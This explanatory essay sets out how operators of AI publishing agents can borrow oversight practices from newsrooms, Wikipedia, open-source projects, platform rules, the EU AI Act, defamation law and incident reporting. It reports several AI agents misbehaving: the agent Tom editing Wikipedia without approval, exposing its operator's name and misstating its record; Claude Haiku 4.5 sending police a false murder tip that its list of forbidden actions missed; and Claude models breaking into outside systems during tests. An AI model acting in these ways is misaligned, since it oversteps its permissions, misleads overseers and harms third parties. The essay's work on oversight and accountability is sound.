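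Newsroom rules depend on reporters having their own reasons to be careful. A reporter who invents a quotation may lose their career and face a lawsuit, so most take care before an editor sees their work. A publishing agent has no career to lose and can't be sued, so any caution has to come from its training, its instructions or the operator's checks.

Journalists also have protections. The Washington Post dismissed the opinion writer Karen Attiah in September 2025 over her social media posts, and an arbitrator later ordered the paper to reinstate her with back pay, Fortune (2026) reports. An operator, however, can stop an agent in seconds without giving anyone a reason, so it has little excuse for waiting until the evidence is complete before pausing an agent after a fault.

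Memory is another difference between reporters and agents. A reporter who has had to apologise for misspelling someone's name will probably check the next one, but an agent may repeat the mistake the next morning unless its notes mention it. So besides publishing a correction, the operator has to change the instructions, the sources or an automatic check, and then look for the same fault in later posts.

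The biggest difference is volume. A newsroom's editors can keep up partly because its reporters write slowly. An editor who spends 15 minutes on each item can handle 32 in an eight-hour day, and an agent can draft that many in minutes. Volume also overwhelms referral. If an agent wrote 1,000 posts a day and one in 20 named somebody, the operator would have 50 held posts to judge every day, and would probably soon approve them out of habit. An operator who wants to use newsroom rules therefore has to limit the agent's output to what a person can properly judge. At the same one-in-20 rate, an operator who can properly judge ten held posts a day could allow the agent no more than about 200 posts a day.

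## Community rules for bots on Wikipedia and elsewhere

Unlike a newsroom, which sets rules for software it runs itself, Wikipedia needs rules for software that other people run. Bots have edited it since 2002. On the English-language edition, the volunteers who write the rules also do most of the checking, and they allow approved bots to make far more edits than anyone could read. According to Wikipedia's bot policy, people can assume that a bot needs no further human decisions once its operator has launched it. The volunteers focus on reviewing the task before the bot starts work.

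### How a bot gets permission

Someone who wants to run a bot posts a request on a public page. The request must state precisely what the bot will do, how often and how fast, and should link to discussions where other editors agreed they wanted the work done. Applicants should already be editors in good standing with experience in that kind of task.

A Wikipedia bot gets its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and its page must identify the operator's account. Operators don't have to give their real names, but they are responsible for the bot's edits and for repairing any damage. They must also answer questions and complaints on Wikipedia, and shouldn't use the bot's account to do so. MJ Rathbun's operator, whom nobody could reach for six days, would have failed the requirement to answer questions.

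A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience, normally authorises a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and fixes mistakes, and other editors can comment. The group can extend the trial if problems turn up. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, an editor complained that a trial of 50 edits shows only whether a bot works technically, and that most editors ignore a bot until it does something they dislike, which invariably happens after approval. The first complaint has statistical support, since 50 edits without a fault rule out only fault rates above about 6%.

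Approval covers only the stated task. The operator may fix bugs and adjust details without asking, but a bot with permission to remove deleted categories from articles needs new permission to remove deleted files. This restriction makes a small trial more informative than you would expect from the 6% figure, because when a bot makes the same kind of change 100,000 times, the first 50 are a good guide to the rest.

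Without explicit approval, a bot normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute, and less urgent work should go slowly enough for people to review it when necessary. At 20 edits a minute, a bot would make 28,800 a day, more than anyone could read. The limit is more useful for containing damage, because an editor who notices a fault after ten minutes has at most 200 edits to undo.

Many bots have a stop button on their page so that other editors can stop them without waiting for the operator. If there isn't one, or the problem is urgent, editors can ask an administrator to block the account. Administrators may also block any bot that runs without approval or goes beyond what was approved. For less urgent problems, editors can request a re-examination, after which the group may withdraw approval or add conditions.

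After a bot's trial, people largely stop reading its individual edits and rely instead on its narrow task, a stop button and the operator's duty to repair damage. The narrow task is the most important safeguard. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, since a misspelling may be part of a quotation. Bots also shouldn't assign people to categories, and a person should check the list of affected articles before a bot adds a sensitive category to any article. The stop button and the duty to repair damage help with the remaining faults only after somebody notices them.

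A publishing agent built on a language model fits this system badly because everything it writes depends on context. Fifty good posts about council meetings don't show that it will handle its first post about a councillor's arrest well. An obscure social media account also lacks Wikipedia's many editors, who might notice a fault. The agent's operator can still adopt parts of the system with little effort. A two-sentence description of the agent's task, written before launch, makes it easier to notice when the agent starts doing something else. Giving a friend a way to pause the account takes a few minutes and helps when the operator is asleep or on holiday.

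### ClueBot NG's tolerated error rate

Reverting vandalism depends on context too, but Wikipedia allows a bot to do it unsupervised if the community has accepted a certain error rate. ClueBot NG has done this work since 2010. Its developers trained it on edits that people had labeled as vandalism or good edits. The bot scores each new edit and reverts it if the score is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the developers first decide what share of good edits they are willing to undo by mistake. They then test the program on edits that it didn't see in training and that have already been sorted into good edits and vandalism. They set the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of good edits exceeds, and accept that the program will catch only the vandalism that scores above it.

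During a trial in November 2010, ClueBot NG's tolerated false-positive rate was 0.25%, which a participant in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) described as generally acceptable. According to its user page, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism at that setting. The developers later lowered the tolerated rate to 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40%. The table applies both settings to 10,000 edits, of which a hypothetical 1,000 are vandalism.

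| Tolerated rate | Good edits undone | Vandalism undone | Vandalism left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.25% | about 23 | 550 | 450 |

The looser setting catches 150 more acts of vandalism and undoes about 14 more good edits, a ratio of about 11 to one. By the expected-cost rule for vetoes, it is the better choice if undoing a good edit does less than 11 times as much harm as leaving vandalism for a person to find. The ratio is lower when vandalism is rarer. If only 200 of the 10,000 edits were vandalism, the looser setting would catch two more acts of vandalism for each extra good edit it undid.

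Each revert comes with a link for reporting a mistake, and volunteers review the reports. The person can also restore the edit, because the bot normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day. But a user in the 2010 trial called the appeals process "arduous" and found it discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine". Although restoring an edit takes seconds, a newcomer who feels unwelcome may never edit again, which is a good reason to keep the tolerated rate of mistaken reverts very low.

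The operator of a publishing agent has much less reason to keep the false-positive rate low, because holding back a harmless joke doesn't offend a stranger. For an account that posts 20 times a day, a tolerated rate of 0.25% would hold about 18 harmless posts a year. A rate of 5% would hold about one a day, but the filter would catch more of the faulty posts. ClueBot NG's method is therefore worth copying with a higher tolerated rate.

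### The agent called Tom

In the first week of March 2026, Tom, an AI agent that used Claude and OpenClaw, began writing and editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of its articles as a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. But volunteers who check new articles recognised its style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then admitted that it was an AI. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unregistered bot, according to ForkLog.

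The editors therefore didn't need to prove that anything in the articles was false. In its 12 March blog post *The Interrogation*, tom-assistant (2026) called the block "fair" because it had edited at scale without applying for approval. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent had skipped the application because the process was slow.

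The block caused a much larger dispute than the articles had. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page, and several days later Lebleu asked on Tom's page what the agent's purpose was. The agent answered at length and gave its operator's full name, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. Another editor posted a string of characters meant to make Claude models stop responding. The string had apparently worked once before, but this time the agent wrote a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment, and asked others to file it formally. An administrator then blocked the agent from that page as well, and it moved to its own blog and to Moltbook, the social network for agents.

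The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of a financial software company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought Tom could do a decent job of adding it. By the agent's account, Jacobs set a general direction, and the agent picked the articles and published its edits without his reviewing them first. Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the angry blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent does when left alone.

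Jacobs had set stricter rules for the blog than for Wikipedia. Each blog post waits 24 to 48 hours and then needs his review, according to tom-assistant in *Tom's Blog*, which cites the MJ Rathbun incident in explaining the delay. If he followed that rule, he read the blog posts before publication but not the agent's Wikipedia edits. Review would have been more useful on Wikipedia, which has far more readers than the blog.

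The delay doesn't seem to have helped the blog much either. The post about the block criticises an editor by username and omits the complaint the agent had filed. In another passage, quoted by Gizmodo, the agent claimed it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, although The Wikipedian dates the account's first edits to the same week as the first flag. Waiting two days lets an angry person calm down, but a language model is unlikely to judge the same draft and notes differently after the wait, so the operator has to compare the draft with the record.

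On 20 March, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Lebleu proposed the guideline, but Tom was at most one reason for it. Editors had been debating AI agents since mid-February. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrators were handling more and more reports about language models and editors were "being overwhelmed".

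Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that agents could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia wouldn't let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Tom could have worked this way, listing missing subjects and sources for people to write about.

### A person who can explain the change

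Open-source software projects face a similar problem, since anyone can propose a change and a volunteer has to review it. Their policies on AI vary, but many require a person to take responsibility for each contribution. Scientific Python, a community for people who write scientific software, offers three template policies of increasing strictness. The least strict requires contributors to disclose that they used AI, review and understand every line, and answer reviewers themselves. The middle one, which resembles the policy of the numerical library NumPy, also requires a maintainer to agree to the change beforehand. The strictest rejects unsolicited AI-generated changes. None of the three allows fully autonomous agents to submit code.

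Requiring people to explain a change tests whether they understand it. A person can sign off on a change without reading it, but will then struggle to answer a reviewer's question about why a line is there. An operator could test human reviewers the same way by occasionally asking them where a claim in an approved post came from.

Other rules limit how much work a contributor can create for reviewers. The package manager Homebrew allows each contributor one open AI-assisted proposal at a time. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, and the data-transfer program curl share the principle that reviewing a change shouldn't take more effort than the change is worth to the project. By that standard, even a correct change can be unwelcome, such as a typo fix that takes an agent a second to make and a maintainer ten minutes to confirm.

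Disclosure rules vary between projects. Contributors to the Linux kernel credit the AI tool in a line attached to the change, while Kubernetes, a system for managing software on servers, forbids such lines and asks for disclosure in the description instead. Some projects prefer no disclosure, because a record of AI use could single them out for criticism later. The operator of an agent that contributes to several projects therefore has to read each project's policy.

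### Labels and replies on social platforms

Social platforms mostly let operators run automated accounts without seeking approval for each task. X's developer policy requires operators to make clear that an account is a bot and who is responsible for it. Bluesky lets operators label their accounts as bots, and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has a profile setting for the same purpose.

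The rules on replies are stricter. X's automation rules permit automated replies only to people who have asked for them or clearly shown that they want contact, and finding someone through a keyword search doesn't count. Operators must also offer a way to opt out. Under Bluesky's guidance for developers, bots should like, repost or reply only when the other person has tagged them, and the platform may take down bots that don't comply. Mastodon leaves such rules to each server, so a bot that is acceptable on one server may break the rules of another.

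A platform can enforce a rule that bots may reply only to people who tag them more easily than a rule that bots must be labelled. Its software can check whether somebody tagged the bot, but finding out whether an unlabelled account is automated takes an investigation. Operators can also build the tag check into their own software, so that the agent cannot reply to anyone who hasn't tagged it.

### Whether bans catch only honest operators

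One objection to all these rules is that they burden only the people who obey them. An honest operator has to wait for approval or accept a ban, while a dishonest one can create an ordinary account and have an agent edit at a human pace. The Wikipedian points out that Wikipedia's existing rules weren't designed to catch an agent like that. Disclosure can also backfire, as it did when Tom's admission gave the editors all the grounds they needed for a block.

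Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced it had found unauthorised edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) explains that the foundation was checking whether its sites had been affected in the same way as others. The foundation also said the agents' traffic may have contributed to an outage five months earlier. The case shows that agents can go unnoticed on Wikipedia's systems for a long time. Because the edits weren't on pages that general readers see, it provides little evidence of how many false claims hidden agents have put into articles.

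Detecting AI writing by its style is unreliable too. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* cites research in which people who often use language models judged correctly about 90% of the time whether an article was AI-generated. It infers that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation, but the number also depends on how many pages are AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that 178 of 3,078 new articles, or about 6%, were flagged as AI-written. If that is the true share, then for every 1,000 pages, an expert who is right 90% of the time about both kinds of page would tag 54 that are AI-written and 94 that are written by people. Most of the accusations would be false, and they would also harm honest writers.

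But the two agents that editors caught in March are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Volunteers flagged Tom's writing before Tom disclosed anything. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had never identified itself, ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that disguised its origin. Administrators blocked it as well. Neither agent was sophisticated, according to The Wikipedian, and the number of undetected agents is unknown.

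Editors also don't always need to know whether an account is automated. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, fast or large-scale editing must stop if it causes errors an attentive person would avoid, whether a bot or a person is responsible. The rule therefore applies whether or not operators disclose that they use automation. It doesn't help against a slow agent whose mistakes look like ordinary human ones, but editors already check for such mistakes because careless people make them too.

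The communities' main argument for a ban is that it saves volunteers' time. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair, and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor can. Suppose an agent writes an article with ten sources in five minutes, and a volunteer needs ten minutes to check each source. Checking one article then takes an hour and 40 minutes, and an agent that writes all day produces 288 articles. A ban lets volunteers remove text once they have good reason to think that a model wrote it, without first having to find an error. This saves time even if the ban deters no one, and the ban also applies to hidden agents once somebody finds them.

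Wikipedia also loses accurate articles this way, possibly including some of Tom's. An approval process for careful operators could recover some of them, but volunteers would have to run it and still check the articles. No volunteer has to approve or repair posts that an operator publishes on their own account. But an operator whose agent contributes to somebody else's site should expect to spend at least as long checking each item as they are asking a volunteer to spend.

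## Legal duties and incident records

Newsrooms and online communities can enforce their rules only on people who want to stay in them, but the law also applies to operators who belong to neither. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires operators to tell readers that AI wrote certain texts, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

### Which texts need a label

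The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, did not delay it. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that the amendment gave extra time only to makers of generative AI systems, who must mark their output in a form that software can detect. That separate duty began on 2 December for systems already on the market. Operators don't have to label texts they published before August, but an essay that an agent wrote in July and the operator published in September needs a label.

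The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so some hobbyists fall outside it. The European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts an activity as professional if someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it. A free joke account run for fun is therefore probably exempt, but a newsletter with paying subscribers probably isn't. The Act also covers operators outside the EU if people use the agent's output in the EU.

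A text needs a label only if the operator publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, but the Commission interprets each part of that test broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Informing the public includes giving opinions. Matters of public interest can be local, and they range from politics and health to scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, and a storm warning on a weather service's social media profile. Fantasy novels don't need a label, and neither does a news summary that only the person who requested it can see.

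An agent's weekly essays on AI or philosophy would probably need a label, as would posts about council meetings. The guidelines exclude short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. That exclusion should cover many jokes, but a joke about a councillor may well express an opinion.

Readers must see the label by the time they first see the text, and the label must be easy to notice. Someone who comes across a post in their feed may never open the account's profile, so a label there may not be enough, and labelling each post is safer.

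### What counts as human review

An operator has to meet two conditions to qualify for the exemption. The first is that the text has undergone human review or editorial control. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and sets fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. A spelling check, an automated review or approval without real engagement isn't enough, and neither is merely having an editorial policy. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed off.

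The second condition is that a person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission says their identity and contact details should be public and easy to find.

The publisher of Redazione Zero, an Italian news site, accepts responsibility for stories that only AI programs have checked. On the Commission's reading, he would meet the second condition but not the first, so the site's stories on public matters would need a label.

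The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and has assessed it as an adequate way to show compliance. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication. Media companies may rely on their existing procedures. In February, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026) that requirements to document review in an earlier draft would be hard to carry out and would interfere with editorial freedom.

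Operators who don't sign have to show compliance another way. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information. An operator who relies on the exemption would be wise to keep a dated record of who read each text, which sources they checked and what they changed. A log showing only that someone clicked "approve" would be poor evidence of a deliberate examination.

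### Whether reading a sample could qualify

The Commission's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention sampling, but reviewing one post in ten almost certainly doesn't exempt the other nine, because the exemption covers text that has itself been reviewed.

An operator who reads only a sample of posts leaves the rest to a policy and perhaps an automated check, and the Commission says both are insufficient. The best counterargument is that sampling still counts as "editorial control", because an editor-in-chief doesn't personally read every article in a newspaper either, and the operator has the same authority to reject any post. But at most newspapers, the editor has delegated the reading of each article to somebody, whereas nobody reads the operator's unsampled posts. Reviewing posts after publication also seems to fail, since people would already have read an unlabelled and unreviewed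 post. The Commission's guidelines are only a first interpretation, which it may revise, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

For most publishing agents, labelling everything is much easier than qualifying for the exemption. Checking all the hypothetical account's posts against their sources would take about 1,200 hours a year, at ten minutes a post. The weekly newsletter could more realistically qualify, since checking each essay would take perhaps two hours. But its readers presumably subscribed because an AI writes it, so the operator would gain nothing by leaving off the label.

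The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower, so a newsletter with a turnover of €50,000 could be fined at most €1,500. The label tells readers that an AI wrote a post, but it does little to reduce the harm if the post makes a false accusation.

### Who is liable for a false accusation

A defamation claim could cost a small operator far more. Broadly, people can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation if someone has communicated it to a third party. Anyone who takes part in communicating it can count as a publisher. An operator sets up the account, supplies the password and can delete the posts, so an injured person would naturally sue the operator, whether or not anyone had read the post before it was published.

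The Hamburg Regional Court took this approach to Grok's account on X in September 2025. The account had posted that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. The court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI and treated the post as the company's own statement, even though software had composed it. xAI built the model and ran the account, so the court didn't have to decide how responsibility is divided when a hobbyist runs an agent on a company's model.

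In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. This was false, and the journalist checked it and never published it. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about errors. Walters had also failed to show negligence or any damage to himself. Operators of public accounts probably can't rely much on this ruling, because their posts reach strangers who haven't been warned about errors and won't check.

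How much the operator's conduct matters in a defamation claim depends on the country. In the United States, a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, while a private person usually only has to show carelessness. In England, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but does have to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

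Not reading an agent's posts is a poor way for an operator to avoid liability. It might help under the American rule for public figures, since it is hard to doubt a statement you have never seen. But the agent may instead attack a private person, as MJ Rathbun arguably did, and letting an agent write about people for months without reading any of it looks careless. The operator also can't claim ignorance after the first complaint.

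Notice matters partly because an agent can repeat an accusation after someone has complained about it. The second post is a new publication, and the operator now knows that the claim is disputed. The operator therefore has to remove the claim from the agent's notes and sources as well as delete the first post.

A prompt correction can also reduce what an operator owes. Under Georgia law, someone who never asked for a correction generally can't win punitive damages, which counted against Walters. In England, a publisher can offer to correct the statement, apologise and pay compensation. If the injured person refuses, the offer is usually a defence unless the publisher had reason to believe the statement was false. An operator can benefit from these rules only if complaints reach it, which is another reason to list an address that a person reads.

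Neither case settles how much review counts as reasonable care, or how far a label such as "written by AI, may contain errors" protects someone who publishes to the general public. Both rulings also carry limited weight, because one came from a trial court in a single state and the other was a preliminary order. Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, so the natural reading is that it doesn't cover text from an operator's own agent, but this remains unclear.

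### What an incident record should hold

An operator who faces a complaint has to show what the agent published, when they learned of the problem and what they did about it. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents falls on companies that provide high-risk systems, so most operators of low-stakes channels will keep records by choice, and they can borrow from existing schemes.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did, gives each event one number and files all press reports about the event under that number. It also lists separately the organisation that built the system, the one that used it, and the people it harmed. An operator can similarly keep one record per fault, however many people complain.

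The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory. The framework distinguishes an incident, which led to harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could have. The OECD's separate news monitor applies the same distinction. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives a short summary and a reason for classing the event as an incident or a hazard. Stating the reason helps because two people can then disagree about the classification without disagreeing about the facts.

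Aviation has the longest experience of recording events that did no harm. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. For a publishing agent, a near miss is a bad draft that a reviewer stopped or a false post that the operator deleted before anyone read it. Near misses are worth recording because they have the same causes as harmful incidents and are more common. Waiving penalties matters when the reviewer is an employee, because someone who loses pay for every missed fault has a good reason not to report faults.

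Most of these schemes serve regulators or researchers, who need to compare thousands of events. One operator can manage with nine fields:

1. the item exactly as published
2. the agent's version, instructions and notes at the time
3. when the item first appeared
4. when someone discovered the fault, and who
5. the people affected
6. the repair
7. whom the operator notified, and when
8. the rule that the operator changed afterwards
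9. how many items the agent published, and how many a person read, over the same period

Nobody can calculate a rate without the ninth field, and NASA warns that its voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. The operator also has to count the right things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the model might have had internet access, found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer examination, and the search found no further cases as severe.

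The first search implies a rate of about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last about one per 120 million. The last set was deliberately broad and presumably included many transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything, so the gap doesn't mean the models behaved 2,500 times better there. An operator who wants to know how often an agent attacks people should likewise count the posts that name someone, as well as all posts.

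### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. The agent wrote to strangers without anyone reading the text first, although it wasn't running a channel and the tip was never public. Enough details of the case are available to fill in most of the incident record. The entries below come mainly from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which both quote Anthropic's report. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the place of discovery, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the change to training.

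| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | A message on a police tip form. The writer recalls seeing someone "matching the description" near a named street and asks the police to get in touch. Name and contact fields empty |
| Agent and instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5, told to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. Forbidden to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive" |
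| First appearance | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. |
| Discovery | 28 September, by Anthropic, in its own test logs |
| People affected | No known harm. The tip could have misled detectives and distressed a victim's family |
| Repair | Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations |
| Notice | To the police on 7 October, or 8 October by Anthropic's account |
| Rule changed | New software to block such actions, and changes to the model's training |
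| Items produced and reviewed | No figure in Fortune or Bot Mutiny |

Even the first field needs care. ABC News and Bot Mutiny both quote the three-sentence tip, but their versions differ by one word. An operator should save the original instead of relying on a copy.

The second field shows the gap in the instructions. Anthropic had listed things the agent must never do, and acknowledged that the list "did not rule out form submissions". Such a list fails whenever its author forgets an action. A safer rule would have let the agent fill in forms but required a person to approve sending them. That person could have decided easily, because the webpage contained no description for anyone to match.

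### What the delay reveals

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By their dates, the delay lasted 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, so most of the delay was in detection, even though Anthropic had the evidence from the first night. A log speeds up detection only if somebody reads it or a program searches it for the right thing. Nineteen days before it found the tip, Anthropic had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts, but that search looked for something more serious, and it is unclear whether it covered this test.

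If Anthropic had waited for a complaint instead of running its own search, the fault might never have been discovered. The tip had gone to spam, so detectives never saw it, and according to Fortune the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. Anthropic can't take credit for the spam filter preventing harm, and officials did not explain why the filter caught the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, the empty contact fields would have made it impossible to question the supposed witness.

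The nine days between discovery and notice are harder to judge. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete, and the one-day conflict over dates may be only the difference between a first message and the meeting that followed. But the police could have ignored the false tip without waiting for a technical review. A two-line warning on 28 September would have been enough, and the explanation could have come later. An operator's escalation rule could likewise require someone to warn the people affected within a day of discovering a serious fault, and allow longer to work out the cause.

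The company and the police also disagree about how serious the case was. Anthropic writes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact", while the police stressed the seriousness of an AI system posing as a witness to a homicide. Both can be right, because the company is describing what happened and the police what could have happened. By the OECD's distinction, the tip looks more like a hazard than an incident. Operators should still give it heavy weight when deciding what to change, since the next such tip may not go to spam.

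Anthropic tested its new software on the cases in its report, and the software blocked all of them. The test is necessary but easy to pass, because the designers already knew the cases. It would be more informative to test the software on cases they hadn't seen and to count how many harmless actions it blocks.

### How much of the record to publish

Anthropic's quotation omits the street name, and the police haven't disclosed which murder the tip concerned, but readers can still judge how bad the tip was. The full text would have linked an invented sighting to a real killing, and people searching for the victim's name might have found it for years.

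The argument for publishing everything is that readers of a summary have to trust its writer to be honest. The AI Village's public transcripts allowed Simon Willison to independently reconstruct the email to Rob Pike. Anthropic's report gives less detail about each case and doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders know about the Philadelphia case because the police spoke publicly.

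A publishing agent's complete logs, though, would contain strangers' messages and the names of people it had insulted. Repeating a false accusation in a public log may count as a new publication under defamation law. European data protection law also gives people some rights over records about them, including the right to request deletion, although an operator may keep what it needs to defend a legal claim.

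A small operator could reasonably keep the full record private and publish a short version of each entry, with the dates, the kind of fault, the repair and the numbers of posts published and read. The public version would name the injured person only if they wanted a public correction. Someone outside the project could occasionally compare the two versions to make it harder to leave out embarrassing entries. On a low-stakes channel, this would take perhaps an hour a year. The operator should keep the private version for at least as long as someone could sue, which is usually one year after publication in England and one to three years in most American states. After that, the operator can delete the names and keep the counts.
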